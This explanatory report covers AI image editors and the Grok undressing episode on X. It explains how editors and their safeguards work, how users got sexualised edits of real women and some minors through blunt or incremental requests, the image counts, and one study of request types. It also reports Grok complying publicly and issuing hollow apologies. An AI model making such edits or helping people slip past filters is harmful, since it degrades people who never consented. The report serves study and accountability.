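# How users get unwanted images out of deployed AI image editors, and how such images are prevented

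## What is an AI image-editing feature, and when is its output unwanted?

An AI image-editing feature is a function of a released product that changes a supplied picture according to a typed instruction. The user uploads a photograph, types that the sofa should be green or the sky darker, and gets back a new version within seconds. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok, the chatbot of the developer xAI, all have one. (SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026 and has since renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence.)

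An output is unwanted if the developer's policy forbids it or the developer never intended the feature to make it. Users get such outputs through elicitation, which means getting a system to produce a given output by the choice of prompt, whether on purpose or by accident. The outputs that cause the most concern are sexualised pictures of real people. Non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII) means AI-made sexualised depictions of a real person, made or shared without consent. If the person is a child, the picture is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a term that includes AI-made material where the law covers it.

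### How a typed instruction changes a picture

Users of an instruction-driven image editor describe only the change they want, whereas early text-driven image models required a description of the finished picture. The survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) gives "Remove the hat" as an example instruction and names InstructPix2Pix as the first study to learn editing from such instructions.

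The obstacle had been training data, since nobody had a large set of before-and-after pictures with matching instructions. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) generated one in *InstructPix2Pix*. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on 700 handwritten examples so that, given a caption, it could write an edit instruction and a caption for the edited picture. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, then generated a matching pair of pictures from the two captions. The model trained on the resulting 454,445 examples worked on real photographs, although the pictures in those examples were all synthetic.

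InstructPix2Pix is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. At each step it estimates the noise three times, once without the source picture or the instruction, once with only the picture, and once with both. One setting multiplies the difference that the picture makes to the estimate, and raising it keeps the result closer to the source. Another multiplies the difference that the instruction makes, and raising it strengthens the edit. There is a tradeoff between these two effects, and Brooks and colleagues found it best to adjust the settings for each example.

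Newer editors use one network both to edit pictures and to generate them from text. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as p(x | y, c), the probability of a new picture x given a source picture y and an instruction c. If y is empty, the network generates a picture from the text alone. An encoder turns the source into tokens, short lists of numbers that represent patches of the picture. The network receives these alongside the tokens of the picture it is generating, with position labels that distinguish the two. In training, the developers blend a finished picture x with random noise ε to get z = (1 − t)x + tε, where t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), and the network learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the picture to the noise. To make an edit, the network starts from pure noise and follows that direction in reverse, with the source and the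 instruction as inputs at every step. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes three to five seconds.

ChatGPT's editor works differently, though the difference hardly matters to the user. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the safety report for the editor's launch, describes an autoregressive model inside the chatbot that builds its output one piece after another.

All these systems output an entirely new picture. When the sofa turns green, the rest of the room looks the same because the model has redrawn it to look the same. Developers work hard to preserve what the user didn't ask to change. In the editing system *DARS* (2026), a planning step rewrites the user's instruction before the image model receives it. The planner's prompt requires it to preserve everything the user did not mention, including identity, and to prefer the smallest valid edit where the wording is ambiguous.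 Preservation still fails at times. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows an editing model beautifying a person and, in another picture, moving an elephant, though neither change was requested.

Faces get special attention because customers notice when they change. Google's *Image editing in Gemini just got a major upgrade* explains that a portrait of a friend that is "close but not quite the same" feels wrong. Batifol and colleagues use software to measure how well an edit preserves a face, by converting the face before and after the edit into numbers and comparing them. One of their demonstrations removes an object covering part of a woman's face, then moves her to a street in Freiburg, then adds snow, and she stays recognisable throughout. The photograph never recorded the part of her face behind the object, so the model invented it and joined it to the familiar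 part. Any edit that uncovers something requires this kind of invention.

A generator that works from text alone can do this to far fewer people. OpenAI's 2025 model could often depict a public figure from a text prompt, but it is hard to describe a private person's face well in a prompt. An editor needs only a single photograph, as Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, their map of the technologies behind NSII. The photograph can show someone other than the user, such as a colleague, a former partner or a stranger on a social network, who has not agreed to the edit and may never learn of it.

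### The model and the product around it

An AI image-editing feature consists of a model, which draws the picture, and the product the developer builds around it. The product includes filters that inspect requests and results, account rules about who may use what, and one or more surfaces, which are the places where users reach the model, such as an app, a website, a social media account or a developer interface. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats all of this as one system that takes in a picture and an instruction, then returns an edited picture (allow), declines (refuse) or fails (error).

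An experiment by Yang and colleagues gives an idea of how much blocking a product adds to its underlying model. Alibaba publishes its Qwen editing model for anyone to run, and also sells access to a version built on it through a developer interface. The researchers sent both versions the same 5,940 requests, pairing 660 pictures with nine instructions, some harmless and some not. The copy on their own machine returned a picture every time. Alibaba's interface blocked 6.8 per cent of requests overall, including 11.8 per cent of those with an unsafe uploaded picture and 1.7 per cent of those with a safe one. It returned only an error code for blocked requests, so the researchers could only infer that a content filter was at work. They also did not grade the returned pictures, which may not all have been harmful. Because the two versions share a base model, the difference in blocking probably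 comes from what Alibaba added around it.

The simplest safeguard in such a wrapper is a refusal, in which the chatbot declines the request before any image is generated. A developer can also run a classifier, a separate model that sorts prompts or images into allowed and disallowed, on the request, the uploaded picture or the result. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for a later editor, describes a further check on the picture and prompt together. OpenAI also compares every upload with a hash list, which contains digital fingerprints of known CSAM. It rejects and reports confirmed matches and bans the account. New images can't be on the list, so OpenAI relies on a classifier to detect them. Classifiers sometimes miss disallowed content and sometimes block harmless requests, an error called over-refusal. OpenAI accepted some over-refusal when it tuned its detector of minors to treat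 doubtful cases as children.

Developers can also build safeguards into the model itself. Batifol and colleagues trained theirs not to produce NSII and CSAM. Someone who downloads an open model gets these safeguards but not the filters, which stay on the developer's servers. Retraining the model can remove the safeguards.

One model can be offered through several surfaces, and the surface affects who sees an edited image. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada, in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), lists three for Grok: a chatbot inside the social network X, the @Grok account that replies in threads there, and a separate app and website. Images that @Grok makes in a public thread are public by default, while those made through the other two surfaces stay private until the user shares them. xAI did not carry out a separate privacy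 assessment for @Grok, arguing that the account was merely another way to reach existing functions. The commissioner disagreed because everyone with access to the thread sees the result. The commissioner seems right, since publication is a large part of the injury to the person in the photograph. Having several surfaces also matters for repairs because, as Ding and colleagues observe, closing one leaves the others open.

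### Forbidden, disputed and unforeseen outputs

Unwanted pictures come about in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

A *forbidden* output is one that the policy bans but the safeguards fail to stop. xAI's acceptable use policy bans depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner", but users still got Grok to produce sexualised pictures of real people. Since the policy already rules out such pictures, the dispute is about why the filters missed them and whether the developer had tried hard enough to stop them.

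A *disputed* output keeps within the policy, but the person depicted or the public objects to it, or it breaks the law. OpenAI loosened its rules when it launched image generation in ChatGPT in March 2025. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by its head of model behaviour, explains that the model had been refusing requests to make a person in a picture look heavier, or to change their eyes to suggest a different ethnicity, and that these refusals implied the traits were offensive in themselves. This is a fair point, but the person in the photograph has no say in the edit and may well object to it.

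OpenAI set up an opt-out list for public figures so that staff would not have to judge who was important enough to protect. Opt-outs for everyone else are harder, because they help only people who know they need one and whom the product can recognise. When someone uploads a snapshot of a stranger, the stranger usually doesn't know to opt out and the product can't recognise them.

Consent raises the same difficulty more sharply. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada noted that Grok's terms of use did not seem to prohibit sexualised pictures of people who had agreed to them, while neither xAI nor X had any process for checking consent. The companies answered that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate. The commissioner held that the companies had built and supplied the tool, and that it was inappropriate to offer such pictures without first verifying consent. On this view, a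 picture can comply with the developer's written rules and still be one that the product should not have made, so a definition of "unwanted" based only on the developer's wishes is too narrow.

An *unforeseen* output is one that nobody at the developer anticipated. Suppose a photo app for children forbids any picture that shows a weapon. A user uploads a photograph of a teddy bear and asks for a pirate costume. The app returns the bear in a hat and an eyepatch, holding a cutlass. The instruction doesn't mention a weapon and the photograph doesn't show one, so a filter that checks only those two inputs for weapons would not block the request.

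The cutlass presumably comes from the training data, where pirates tend to carry one. OpenAI notes that generated images typically contain many details that the prompt did not specify, and wants its model to choose details that suit the context. When Brooks and colleagues had their model add boats to a lake, it also added ripples to the water. When they asked it to make people look like doctors or flight attendants, the results followed stereotypes about which sex does which job. Both the welcome ripples and the unwanted stereotypes come from the same learned associations.

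The app's developer could block the word "pirate", which would be over-refusal, or run a weapons classifier on the finished picture, which would catch the cutlass and perhaps also a harmless hook. The cutlass broke the rule from the start, but nobody had imagined that a costume could break it until the first complaint. Whichever fix the developer chooses, once the team knows about the problem and includes costumes in its tests, the next cutlass is an ordinary safeguard failure. Similarly, OpenAI's system card for its image generator DALL·E 3 describes harmless but leading prompts that could produce racy pictures in early versions. By the time it published the card, OpenAI had built an evaluation to measure how often they did.

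A single episode can belong under more than one of these headings, as when users of xAI's model made forbidden pictures in unforeseen numbers. In its privacy assessment, xAI recognised that someone might use the model to make images for sexual exploitation, and it rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes (realistic AI-made pictures of people) as a low risk. The commissioner found that xAI had not considered that a large number of users might do this.

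### From face-swapping tools to mass-market editors

In the 1990s, people faked nude photographs of celebrities with ordinary editing software. They began using AI for this in December 2017, when, according to Ding and colleagues, Reddit users generated dozens of nude pictures of famous women with a face-swap model. Such models required technical skill and gave uneven results. DeepNude, a 2019 app, required no such skill and had more than 95,000 active users. It could not produce pictures of men because its maker had trained it only on pictures of women.

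A market of "nudify" services followed, in which a customer uploads a photograph of a clothed person and receives a sexualised version within minutes. The research firm Graphika tracked 34 of them and counted over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Such abusive images are unwanted output for the developer of a general-purpose editor, who wants it to make edits such as turning a sofa green, but not for the makers of nudify services, who sell them.

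General-purpose AI image editors reached a mass audience in 2025. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in March. By May, Gemini users could upload personal photographs and change the background or their hair colour, according to PetaPixel's *Google Gemini AI App Can Now Edit Your Photos* (2025). In July, xAI gave Grok a new model that was better at preserving the original person's face. Google released its own improved editor in late August. Marini's *4 tips for using Nano Banana to create amazing images* (2025) reports that it had produced over 5 billion images by 2 October, counting both edits and images made from text.

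Specialist tools were still available. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 count by the Tech Transparency Project of 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs. But users no longer had to look for a specialist tool, because general-purpose editors could also produce sexualised pictures of real people. In late December 2025, xAI added an edit button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people.

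## What happened when X put Grok's image editor beside every photo?

When xAI added the edit button to X in late December 2025, Grok had already been editing strangers' photographs in public for eight months. Grok first generated images in August 2024, using another company's model and only in the chatbot inside X. xAI switched to its own model, Aurora, in December 2024. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, xAI extended image generation to the @Grok account in March 2025. About a month later, the account could also edit pictures.

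From then on, any X user could reply to someone else's photo, tag @Grok and type a change, and the edited picture would appear under the original. By April, X's phone app also offered editing, but only in a menu that opened when the user pressed and held a picture. Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025) describes this option as hard to notice.

### Warnings in May and August 2025

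Within weeks, people were using the account to undress women in photographs. Maiberg (2025), in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X*, reported on 6 May that users were replying to women's photographs with requests to strip them, and that @Grok was answering in the thread with pictures of the same women in bikinis or lingerie. The tip came from Kolina Koltai of the investigative journalism group Bellingcat. Gizmodo reported that dozens of users were doing this and traced the practice to Kenya. Citizen Digital's *Kenyans on X raise alarm after users use Grok AI chatbot* had covered the complaints there and cited reports of the same practice in India.

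Gizmodo noted that the account refused requests for complete nudity but granted requests for underwear. Some safeguard therefore existed, but it still let a stranger get a picture of a real woman in lingerie, posted under her own photograph.

Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* reported later the same month that, after the press coverage, the account had begun to answer such requests with "I can't help with that". xAI therefore almost certainly knew of the misuse seven months before the surge, and it could stop at least the most obvious form of it. The fix didn't last. In July xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine, which preserved faces better, but it is unclear whether the change weakened the block.

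In August xAI introduced "Spicy Mode" on the Grok website, which could produce adult content including full nudity, according to the timeline in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European nonprofit AI Forensics. That same month a group of civil-society and child-safety organisations warned in a letter that xAI was one small step away from "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes", a risk that the events of May had already made foreseeable. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) quotes the letter and one of its signatories, Tyler Johnston of the AI watchdog The Midas Project, who had considered the image generator a nudification tool in waiting.

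### From the edit button to the restrictions

On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures across X. The button appeared when a user hovered over a picture and opened a text box for the instruction. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reported that the feature was on by default, that nobody could opt out, and that X did not notify people when others edited their pictures. Elon Musk, the owner of X, promoted the feature on 25 December with a video of a harmless edit to a photo of a couple. Many early protests came from artists, who said they would stop posting their work, but one user warned on 24 December that the button put everybody with a family photo on the site at risk.

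The button and the @Grok account worked differently, though news reports often treated them as the same thing. Clicking the button took the user to Grok's website, which made the picture. The user could then download it or post it on X, whereas @Grok published its pictures straight away. The Canadian commissioner found that the complaints about sexualised images arose mainly from the account, but the button mattered too, because every user of X could see from it that every picture was open to editing.

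X and xAI say they learned on 28 December that people were using Grok to make non-consensual sexual images. They started a crisis protocol and began searching for offending posts. The same day, the automated @Grok account apologised for making and sharing a sexualised image of minors, but this did not commit either company to anything. According to *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, the chatbot replied to many complaints with regrets and promises to remove the image, while images stayed up and new ones kept appearing.

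On New Year's Eve, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that @Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds from that day to 8 January. It had posted 311,762 in the nine days before, so the daily average rose about fourteenfold.

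The edit button was live for about a week of those earlier nine days, 22 to 30 December, so its launch alone did not set off the flood of public images. The jump coincides with Musk's posts, and Conger and colleagues say interest exploded that day. The dates can't show how much of the jump he caused, because users were also copying one another.

Musk at first treated the pictures as a joke, responding on 2 January with laughing emojis to edits of famous people in bikinis. On 3 January he wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would suffer the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, but the threat did not change the tool. xAI answered Reuters' questions about sexualised images of children with "Legacy Media Lies". On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history and did not mention the images.

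People who complained to X got little help. A 23-year-old student told Bloomberg that she and her friends had reported two altered pictures of her and never got a response. When she reported a different post by one of the users responsible, X replied that it had found no violation of its rules.

X and xAI later told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had purposely circumvented the safeguards by choosing innocuous-sounding words. AI Forensics disputes this and says that straightforward requests were enough. Both kinds of request occurred, but the evidence suggests that most users made straightforward ones. Reuters watched @Grok comply with undisguised requests, and the press had described equally blunt ones in May.

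xAI changed the product on 8 January, eleven days after the companies say they became aware of the problem. It restricted image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers, and it told the commissioner that it had also stopped the account from responding to prompts that would produce sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. On 14 January, according to xAI, it applied the same block to the chatbot inside X and to the separate Grok app and website, for all users. (European reports often date these steps 9 and 15 January.) The commissioner considered the response too slow, and Conger and colleagues found that the app and website still allowed users to make sexual content after the announcement.

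### How four steps became one

AI apps for undressing people had existed, and had customers, since 2019. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, argue that X's contribution was to merge four separate steps. Previously, someone who wanted a sexualised picture of a real person first had to get a tool, usually a nudify app, a website or a specially trained model. They then had to obtain and upload a photograph of the target, generate the picture in private, and take it somewhere else to spread it.

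Finding and running the tool took effort and often money, and spreading the picture required a separate place to host it. Fontana and colleagues put the most emphasis on the gap between making the picture and distributing it. They don't explain why, but the reason is probably that someone who makes a picture may never share it, because they lose interest, reconsider or fear getting caught.

On X, the image editor is part of the social network. The target has usually already posted the photograph there, and if not, the user can attach one to the request. Grok posts the generated image in a public reply, so a user can choose a target, make an image of her and publish it by typing one sentence, without having to handle the image.

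Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, told Reuters that just before midnight on New Year's Eve she posted a photo her fiancé had taken of her in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day, she saw in her notifications that users were asking Grok to strip her to a bikini. She assumed Grok would not comply, but nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X. When she protested, other users asked for more explicit ones.

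People normally used @Grok by calling it into someone else's thread. For *Grok Unleashed*, the original AI Forensics report, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95.3 per cent were replies, and 97.5 per cent of the replies were written under somebody else's post. At least a quarter of the posts asked for an image, but the figures cover every kind of request, including factual questions, so they don't give the share of image requests made under other people's posts.

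Other users could also learn what to ask from the published results, because anyone reading the thread could see each request and whether it had worked. Nudify apps don't show a customer's requests to other people in this way. *Grok’d*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, examined abusive requests from one hour on 7 January and found similar or repeated language in more than half. It also found dozens of near-identical requests that looked copied and pasted, though some users may have come up with the same obvious wording independently.

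The argument explains how abuse on this scale was possible, but it explains the timing less well. The four steps had been combined into one since about April 2025, when @Grok gained the ability to edit images, yet the misuse attracted far less attention for most of that year. The button added in December supplied the tool and the photograph, but users still had to decide separately whether to publish the result. Something else must have drawn so many users at the end of December, most likely Musk's posts and users' imitation of one another.

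The amount of abuse also depends on what the product agrees to make and for whom, so it can change even while requesting and publishing an image remain a single act. Fontana and colleagues sampled the account's public conversations in February and March 2026, when this was still the case, and found NSII in about 3 per cent of those in which Grok had generated an image.

### How many images?

@Grok posted its output publicly, so outsiders could count it within days. News reports most often repeated the estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's figures. Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher, gave her own figures to Bloomberg. The table lists these with the other counts from the period.

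| Who counted | Period | Material | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images posted by @Grok | Images showing people in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH, in The Decoder | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 4.4 million images, of which AI models examined 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
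| Oh, in The Star | 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | Images posted by @Grok | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 6,700 an hour |
| Reuters | Ten minutes on 2 January | Public requests to @Grok | Attempts to put people in bikinis | 102 |
| CIR | One hour on 7 January | Public requests found by keyword | Requests for abusive edits | About 1,625 |

CCDH's total of 4.6 million images is consistent with the New York Times's 4.4 million because it covers two more days, 29 and 30 December, both before the jump. CCDH seems to have started on 29 December because it took that as the feature's launch date, as Holyrood reports. The Canadian commissioner, however, dates the button to 23 and 24 December and editing through @Grok to the previous spring.

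Differing definitions account for much of the spread between 41 and 65 per cent. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH counted a photorealistic image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, angle or situation; in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing; or with sexual fluids. Bouchaud asked Google's Gemini model, among other things, whether anyone in the picture was in minimal attire such as underwear or a bikini. CCDH would count a fully dressed person in a sexual pose, but Bouchaud would not. Both could count a beach photograph in which the user had changed only the sky.

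Conger and colleagues counted a narrower category, sexual images of women. They used one AI model to detect women and another to classify whether the picture was sexual, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They took the models' results from 1 to 7 January and applied a deliberately cautious share to all nine days. Their estimate is close to CCDH's when only women are counted. Newswav reports that almost two million of CCDH's estimated images showed women, about 43 per cent of its total.

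That would leave around a million sexualised images without women in them, more than Bouchaud's sample would suggest. Women made up 81 per cent of the people in minimal attire in that sample, and the same proportion here would leave fewer than 600,000. The labelling models may have classified images differently, or putting men in bikinis may have become more popular after Musk did it with a picture of himself.

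The figures also depend on the sampling dates. Bouchaud's sample ends on 1 January, just as the surge was starting, and he says it isn't exhaustive. In a later AI Forensics sample, from 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10 per cent of @Grok's images showed people in minimal attire. By then only paying users could make images with @Grok, so the two samples differ in users as well as dates.

Oh's figures are harder to reconcile with the rest. She calculated that 85 per cent of Grok's images were sexualised, the highest share of all, but her hourly rate is low. If 6,700 images an hour were 85 per cent of the total, @Grok was posting about 7,900 an hour, while the New York Times total averages more than 20,000 an hour. Either 5 and 6 January were unusually quiet, which seems unlikely given Bier's announcement of record engagement, or Oh's collection missed much of the output. The 85 per cent may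 also refer to a longer period than those 24 hours. Her rate is best read as a rough minimum for that day. *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs*, a WIRED article by Tenbarge, gives two later figures from Oh, more than 7,700 an hour on 7 January and more than 1,500 an hour around the time of the first restrictions.

Reuters and CIR counted requests, and their totals are much smaller largely because of how they collected them. Reuters reviewed one ten-minute stretch around midday in New York. The New York Times data averages about 3,400 images of all kinds every ten minutes, so the 102 requests Reuters counted can hardly have been all of them, even if 2 January was well below average. Most of the requests also disappeared from X within 90 minutes. CIR searched by keyword because its access to X's data was limited, and would have missed requests that used other words.

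Reuters found that @Grok fully complied in at least 21 of the 102 cases. It partly complied in seven more, for instance by stripping a woman only to her underwear. Together these make up a little over a quarter of the cases. Reuters could not establish the outcome of every request, so the safeguards did not necessarily stop the rest.

### Was the comparison figure per site?

Bloomberg compared Oh's 6,700 images an hour with the output of the other leading sites for AI undressing. It said that the "other top five websites" averaged 79 new images an hour, which could mean 79 on each site or 79 on all of them together.

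Later figures show that 79 images an hour was the combined output of the top five dedicated sites, not the output of each. Tenbarge reports from Oh's data that X was producing 20 times as much sexualised deepfake material as those five sites combined when @Grok's rate was just over 1,500 an hour, which is about 19 times 79. If each site had produced 79, @Grok's output would have been only about four times their total of 395. heise's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* also treats the figure as a combined one. The five sites therefore averaged about 16 images an hour each, and on 5 and 6 January @Grok was posting some 85 times as many as all five together.

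The comparison shows how much more Grok put on public web pages. It leaves out pictures that customers of nudify services made and kept to themselves, so it can't show that Grok produced more such pictures than that whole market. Conger and colleagues report that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023. At Oh's rate, @Grok posted that many pictures in less than seven hours, although a still picture takes far less work than a video.

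### The figures for children

Bouchaud's widely circulated figure of 2 per cent is the share of images, about 400 of 20,000, in which somebody appeared to be 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. It is not a share of sexualised images, and it includes people who look 18 and may be adults. Bouchaud checked this subset by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15 per cent of the full sample.

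CCDH identified 101 sexualised images of children in its sample of 20,000, or about 0.5 per cent. Scaling that rate up to 4.6 million images gives 23,338. Because the estimate rests on only 101 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age from a face could widen it. Applying Bouchaud's rate of 0.15 per cent to the same total gives around 7,000. A lower result is unsurprising, because his hand count covered only clothing, in a slightly earlier period, and could include only images that Gemini had already marked as showing someone young.

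Even the lower figure means thousands of images in eleven days. Neither organisation was applying a criminal statute, so their figures don't establish how many of the images meet the legal definition of CSAM. Holyrood reported that 29 of the 101 images in CCDH's sample were still online on 15 January.

### What the counts leave out

None of the large estimates measures NSII. Engadget notes that CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its three million include pictures that Grok made from text alone, which may not show real people. The Journal adds that CCDH did not say how many images lacked the subject's consent. Some users asked for sexualised pictures of themselves. The Canadian commissioner's report nevertheless restates the estimate as three million "sexualized deepfakes", which the method does not support, although the commissioner takes no position on the exact volume.

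None of the tallies of sexualised images would include abusive edits that are not sexual enough, such as one that removed only a woman's headscarf. WIRED reviewed 500 Grok images from 6 to 9 January and found that in about 5 per cent, users had stripped a woman of religious or cultural clothing or forced her into it. Tenbarge describes an edit, viewed more than 700,000 times, that removed three women's hijabs and put the women in partly see-through dresses.

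The biggest omission is images that Grok made outside public threads, including those that users made with the edit button but did not post, or made in the private chatbot or the app. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), CCDH sampled images that Grok had publicly posted on X. Bouchaud, Oh and the New York Times also worked from @Grok's posts. The commissioner asked the companies for their own estimates of harmful images. X said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing CSAM or non-consensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada. xAI said that it had no reliable way to produce a breakdown for its app and website.

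## What do users ask for, and whom do they target?

Most of the January counts covered only finished images, not the requests behind them. For *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate collected neither the prompts nor the original photographs, so it could not tell whether an original was already sexualised. To learn what users ask for, Fontana and colleagues read each request alongside the original picture and the edited one in about 50,000 public exchanges with Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026, some weeks after xAI had restricted the feature.

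### A sample of Grok's public conversations

In late 2025 the researchers asked X for data under the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request a large platform's public data to study systemic risks. After X declined, they set up ten accounts to load the page of @Grok's latest replies at random times of day. Each visit returned about twenty recent conversations, and with a limit of roughly 3,000 visits a day, they gathered around 60,000 conversations daily. They acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules.

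Unlike a keyword search, such as the one CIR ran in January, this sampling method can include a request whatever words the user chose. The sample is still only approximately random, and it misses anything that disappeared from the page before a visit.

The study collected 2,039,067 conversations, of which 51,477, or about one in forty, contained an image made by Grok. That is far below the share of image requests in Bouchaud's December posts, but he counted requests whether or not Grok granted them, and everyone could use the feature then. By February only paying subscribers could generate images through @Grok, so the study describes what paying users did in public after the surge had passed.

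### From 2,643 flagged conversations to 3 per cent

Fontana and colleagues first sorted the conversations with Qwen3.5, a vision-language model (one that takes in both text and pictures) run on their own machines. They gave it the user's request, Grok's reply and any earlier post that provided context. The model was asked whether the user explicitly requested NSII and whether Grok complied, based on a comparison of the pictures before and after. It could not retrieve the images in 1,436 conversations, which left 50,041. It answered yes to both questions for 2,643 of these.

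Three of the researchers then independently labelled 200 conversations, half of which the model had flagged. Their agreement was 0.725 for the request and 0.736 for Grok's compliance, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed about whether a picture showed a real person, whether the same person appeared before and after, and whether the result counted as intimate. The model flagged more than 98 per cent of the conversations that a majority of the three labelled NSII, but also many others.

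Because of these false alarms, one annotator reviewed all 2,643 flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, rejecting more than four in ten. The researchers used a single annotator to expose fewer people to disturbing material, so every borderline case in the final count depends on one person's judgement.

Consent was harder to establish because the researchers could not verify who was typing, so they used the user's wording as a proxy. Of the 50,041 conversations, the user claimed to be the person in the picture in 57 and referred to somebody else in 1,469 (2.94 per cent). Together, these 1,526 cases make up 3.05 per cent of the conversations.

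The range of 2.94 to 3.05 per cent is not a margin of error. It reflects only the decision to include or exclude those 57 conversations, and the real uncertainty is a good deal larger. The model had flagged half of the 200 test conversations, but it flagged only about one in twenty in the full set. The test is therefore little help in estimating how many cases are among the 47,398 conversations that the model did not flag and nobody checked. The published figures are consistent with one miss among the 100 unflagged test conversations. One miss is far too few to support an estimate, but if the same rate held for all the unflagged conversations, there would be about 470 more cases and the share would be about 4 per cent.

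The missing images make the 3 per cent estimate less certain, because users or X may have deleted some of them for being abusive. If all 1,436 unreadable conversations had contained NSII, which is very unlikely, the share would be just under 6 per cent. The annotator may also have wrongly confirmed some cases, which would inflate the estimate. On balance, 3 per cent is more likely to be too low than too high.

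The figure is also a share of conversations in which Grok made a picture. It excludes requests that Grok refused, so it can't be used to measure how often users tried or how often a safeguard stopped them. It also excludes pictures that came out sexualised when the user had not explicitly asked for that. Comparing it with January's 41 to 65 per cent would not measure a decline, because those counts were not limited to NSII. Fontana and colleagues have no earlier sample of their own and say they cannot tell whether NSII had become more or less common.

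It persisted over the five weeks. The share was in the low single digits on most days, rose above 4 per cent on several, and peaked slightly above 6 per cent.

### Mostly changes of clothing

The researchers sorted the requests with LLooM, a tool that uses a language model to group similar conversation summaries and name each group. LLooM proposed twelve kinds of request. The researchers dropped one that only restated that the edits were non-consensual, and a model scored all 1,526 conversations against the other eleven.

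Users asked for more revealing clothing in 60.4 per cent of the conversations, for a sexualised outfit in 54.1 per cent, and for less clothing or more nudity in 42.2 per cent. They asked to add effects, props or people in about a quarter, to change the pose or camera angle in 20.2 per cent, and to enlarge a part of the body in about a tenth.

These shares overlap heavily. Three-quarters of the conversations matched at least two kinds, and the median conversation matched three. Some of the overlap comes from the definitions, since a sexualised outfit is usually also a more revealing one, and a single request can therefore count several times. Requests about pose did not cluster with any other kind, and a user can have a picture sexualised by changing the person's pose but not their clothes.

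The eleven published shares add up to an average of 2.76 kinds per conversation. Fontana and colleagues report an average of 2.94 for their main count and 2.76 for a stricter count, in which the scoring model had to agree strongly. The published shares therefore probably come from the stricter count and run slightly low, though the order of the categories is almost the same either way. A more serious limitation is that the researchers tested how stable the categories were, but not whether a person would have sorted the requests in the same way.

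Users specifically asked for swimwear in only 5.2 per cent of conversations, although such edits had come to symbolise the January surge. xAI's January block on them may have had some effect, or the trend may have passed. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

Many of the edits would be unremarkable if a shop made them to a photograph of a model who had agreed to them. The request becomes abusive because of who is in the picture and the combined effect of the changes. Fontana and colleagues describe much of the activity as incremental editing. Gradual requests succeed because of how safeguards work, but users hardly needed them in the first days of the surge, when blunt requests were enough.

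CIR compared requests about women with requests about men in its one-hour sample from 7 January. Of the 1,168 requests to edit a woman's picture, 98 per cent were sexualised, compared with 66 per cent of the 457 about men. The sexualised requests about men often mixed sexual content with ridicule by making the man look fat, childish or feminine. Men were also the targets of more requests for ethnic or racial caricatures. CIR had selected the requests by keyword, so its percentages partly reflect its search terms. The difference in tone still suggests that some users wanted to humiliate a person in front of an audience and that a sexual picture was one of several means.

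### Who is in the pictures

In the Fontana sample, 85.9 per cent of the confirmed conversations targeted one person, 11.6 per cent targeted two, and the rest targeted more. The researchers recorded one entry for each target in each conversation, so someone targeted in ten conversations appears ten times. Of these entries, 80.9 per cent were for feminine-presenting targets and 19.1 per cent for masculine-presenting ones. The model's labels for presentation matched the human annotators' labels in 99.5 per cent of the entries the annotators checked.

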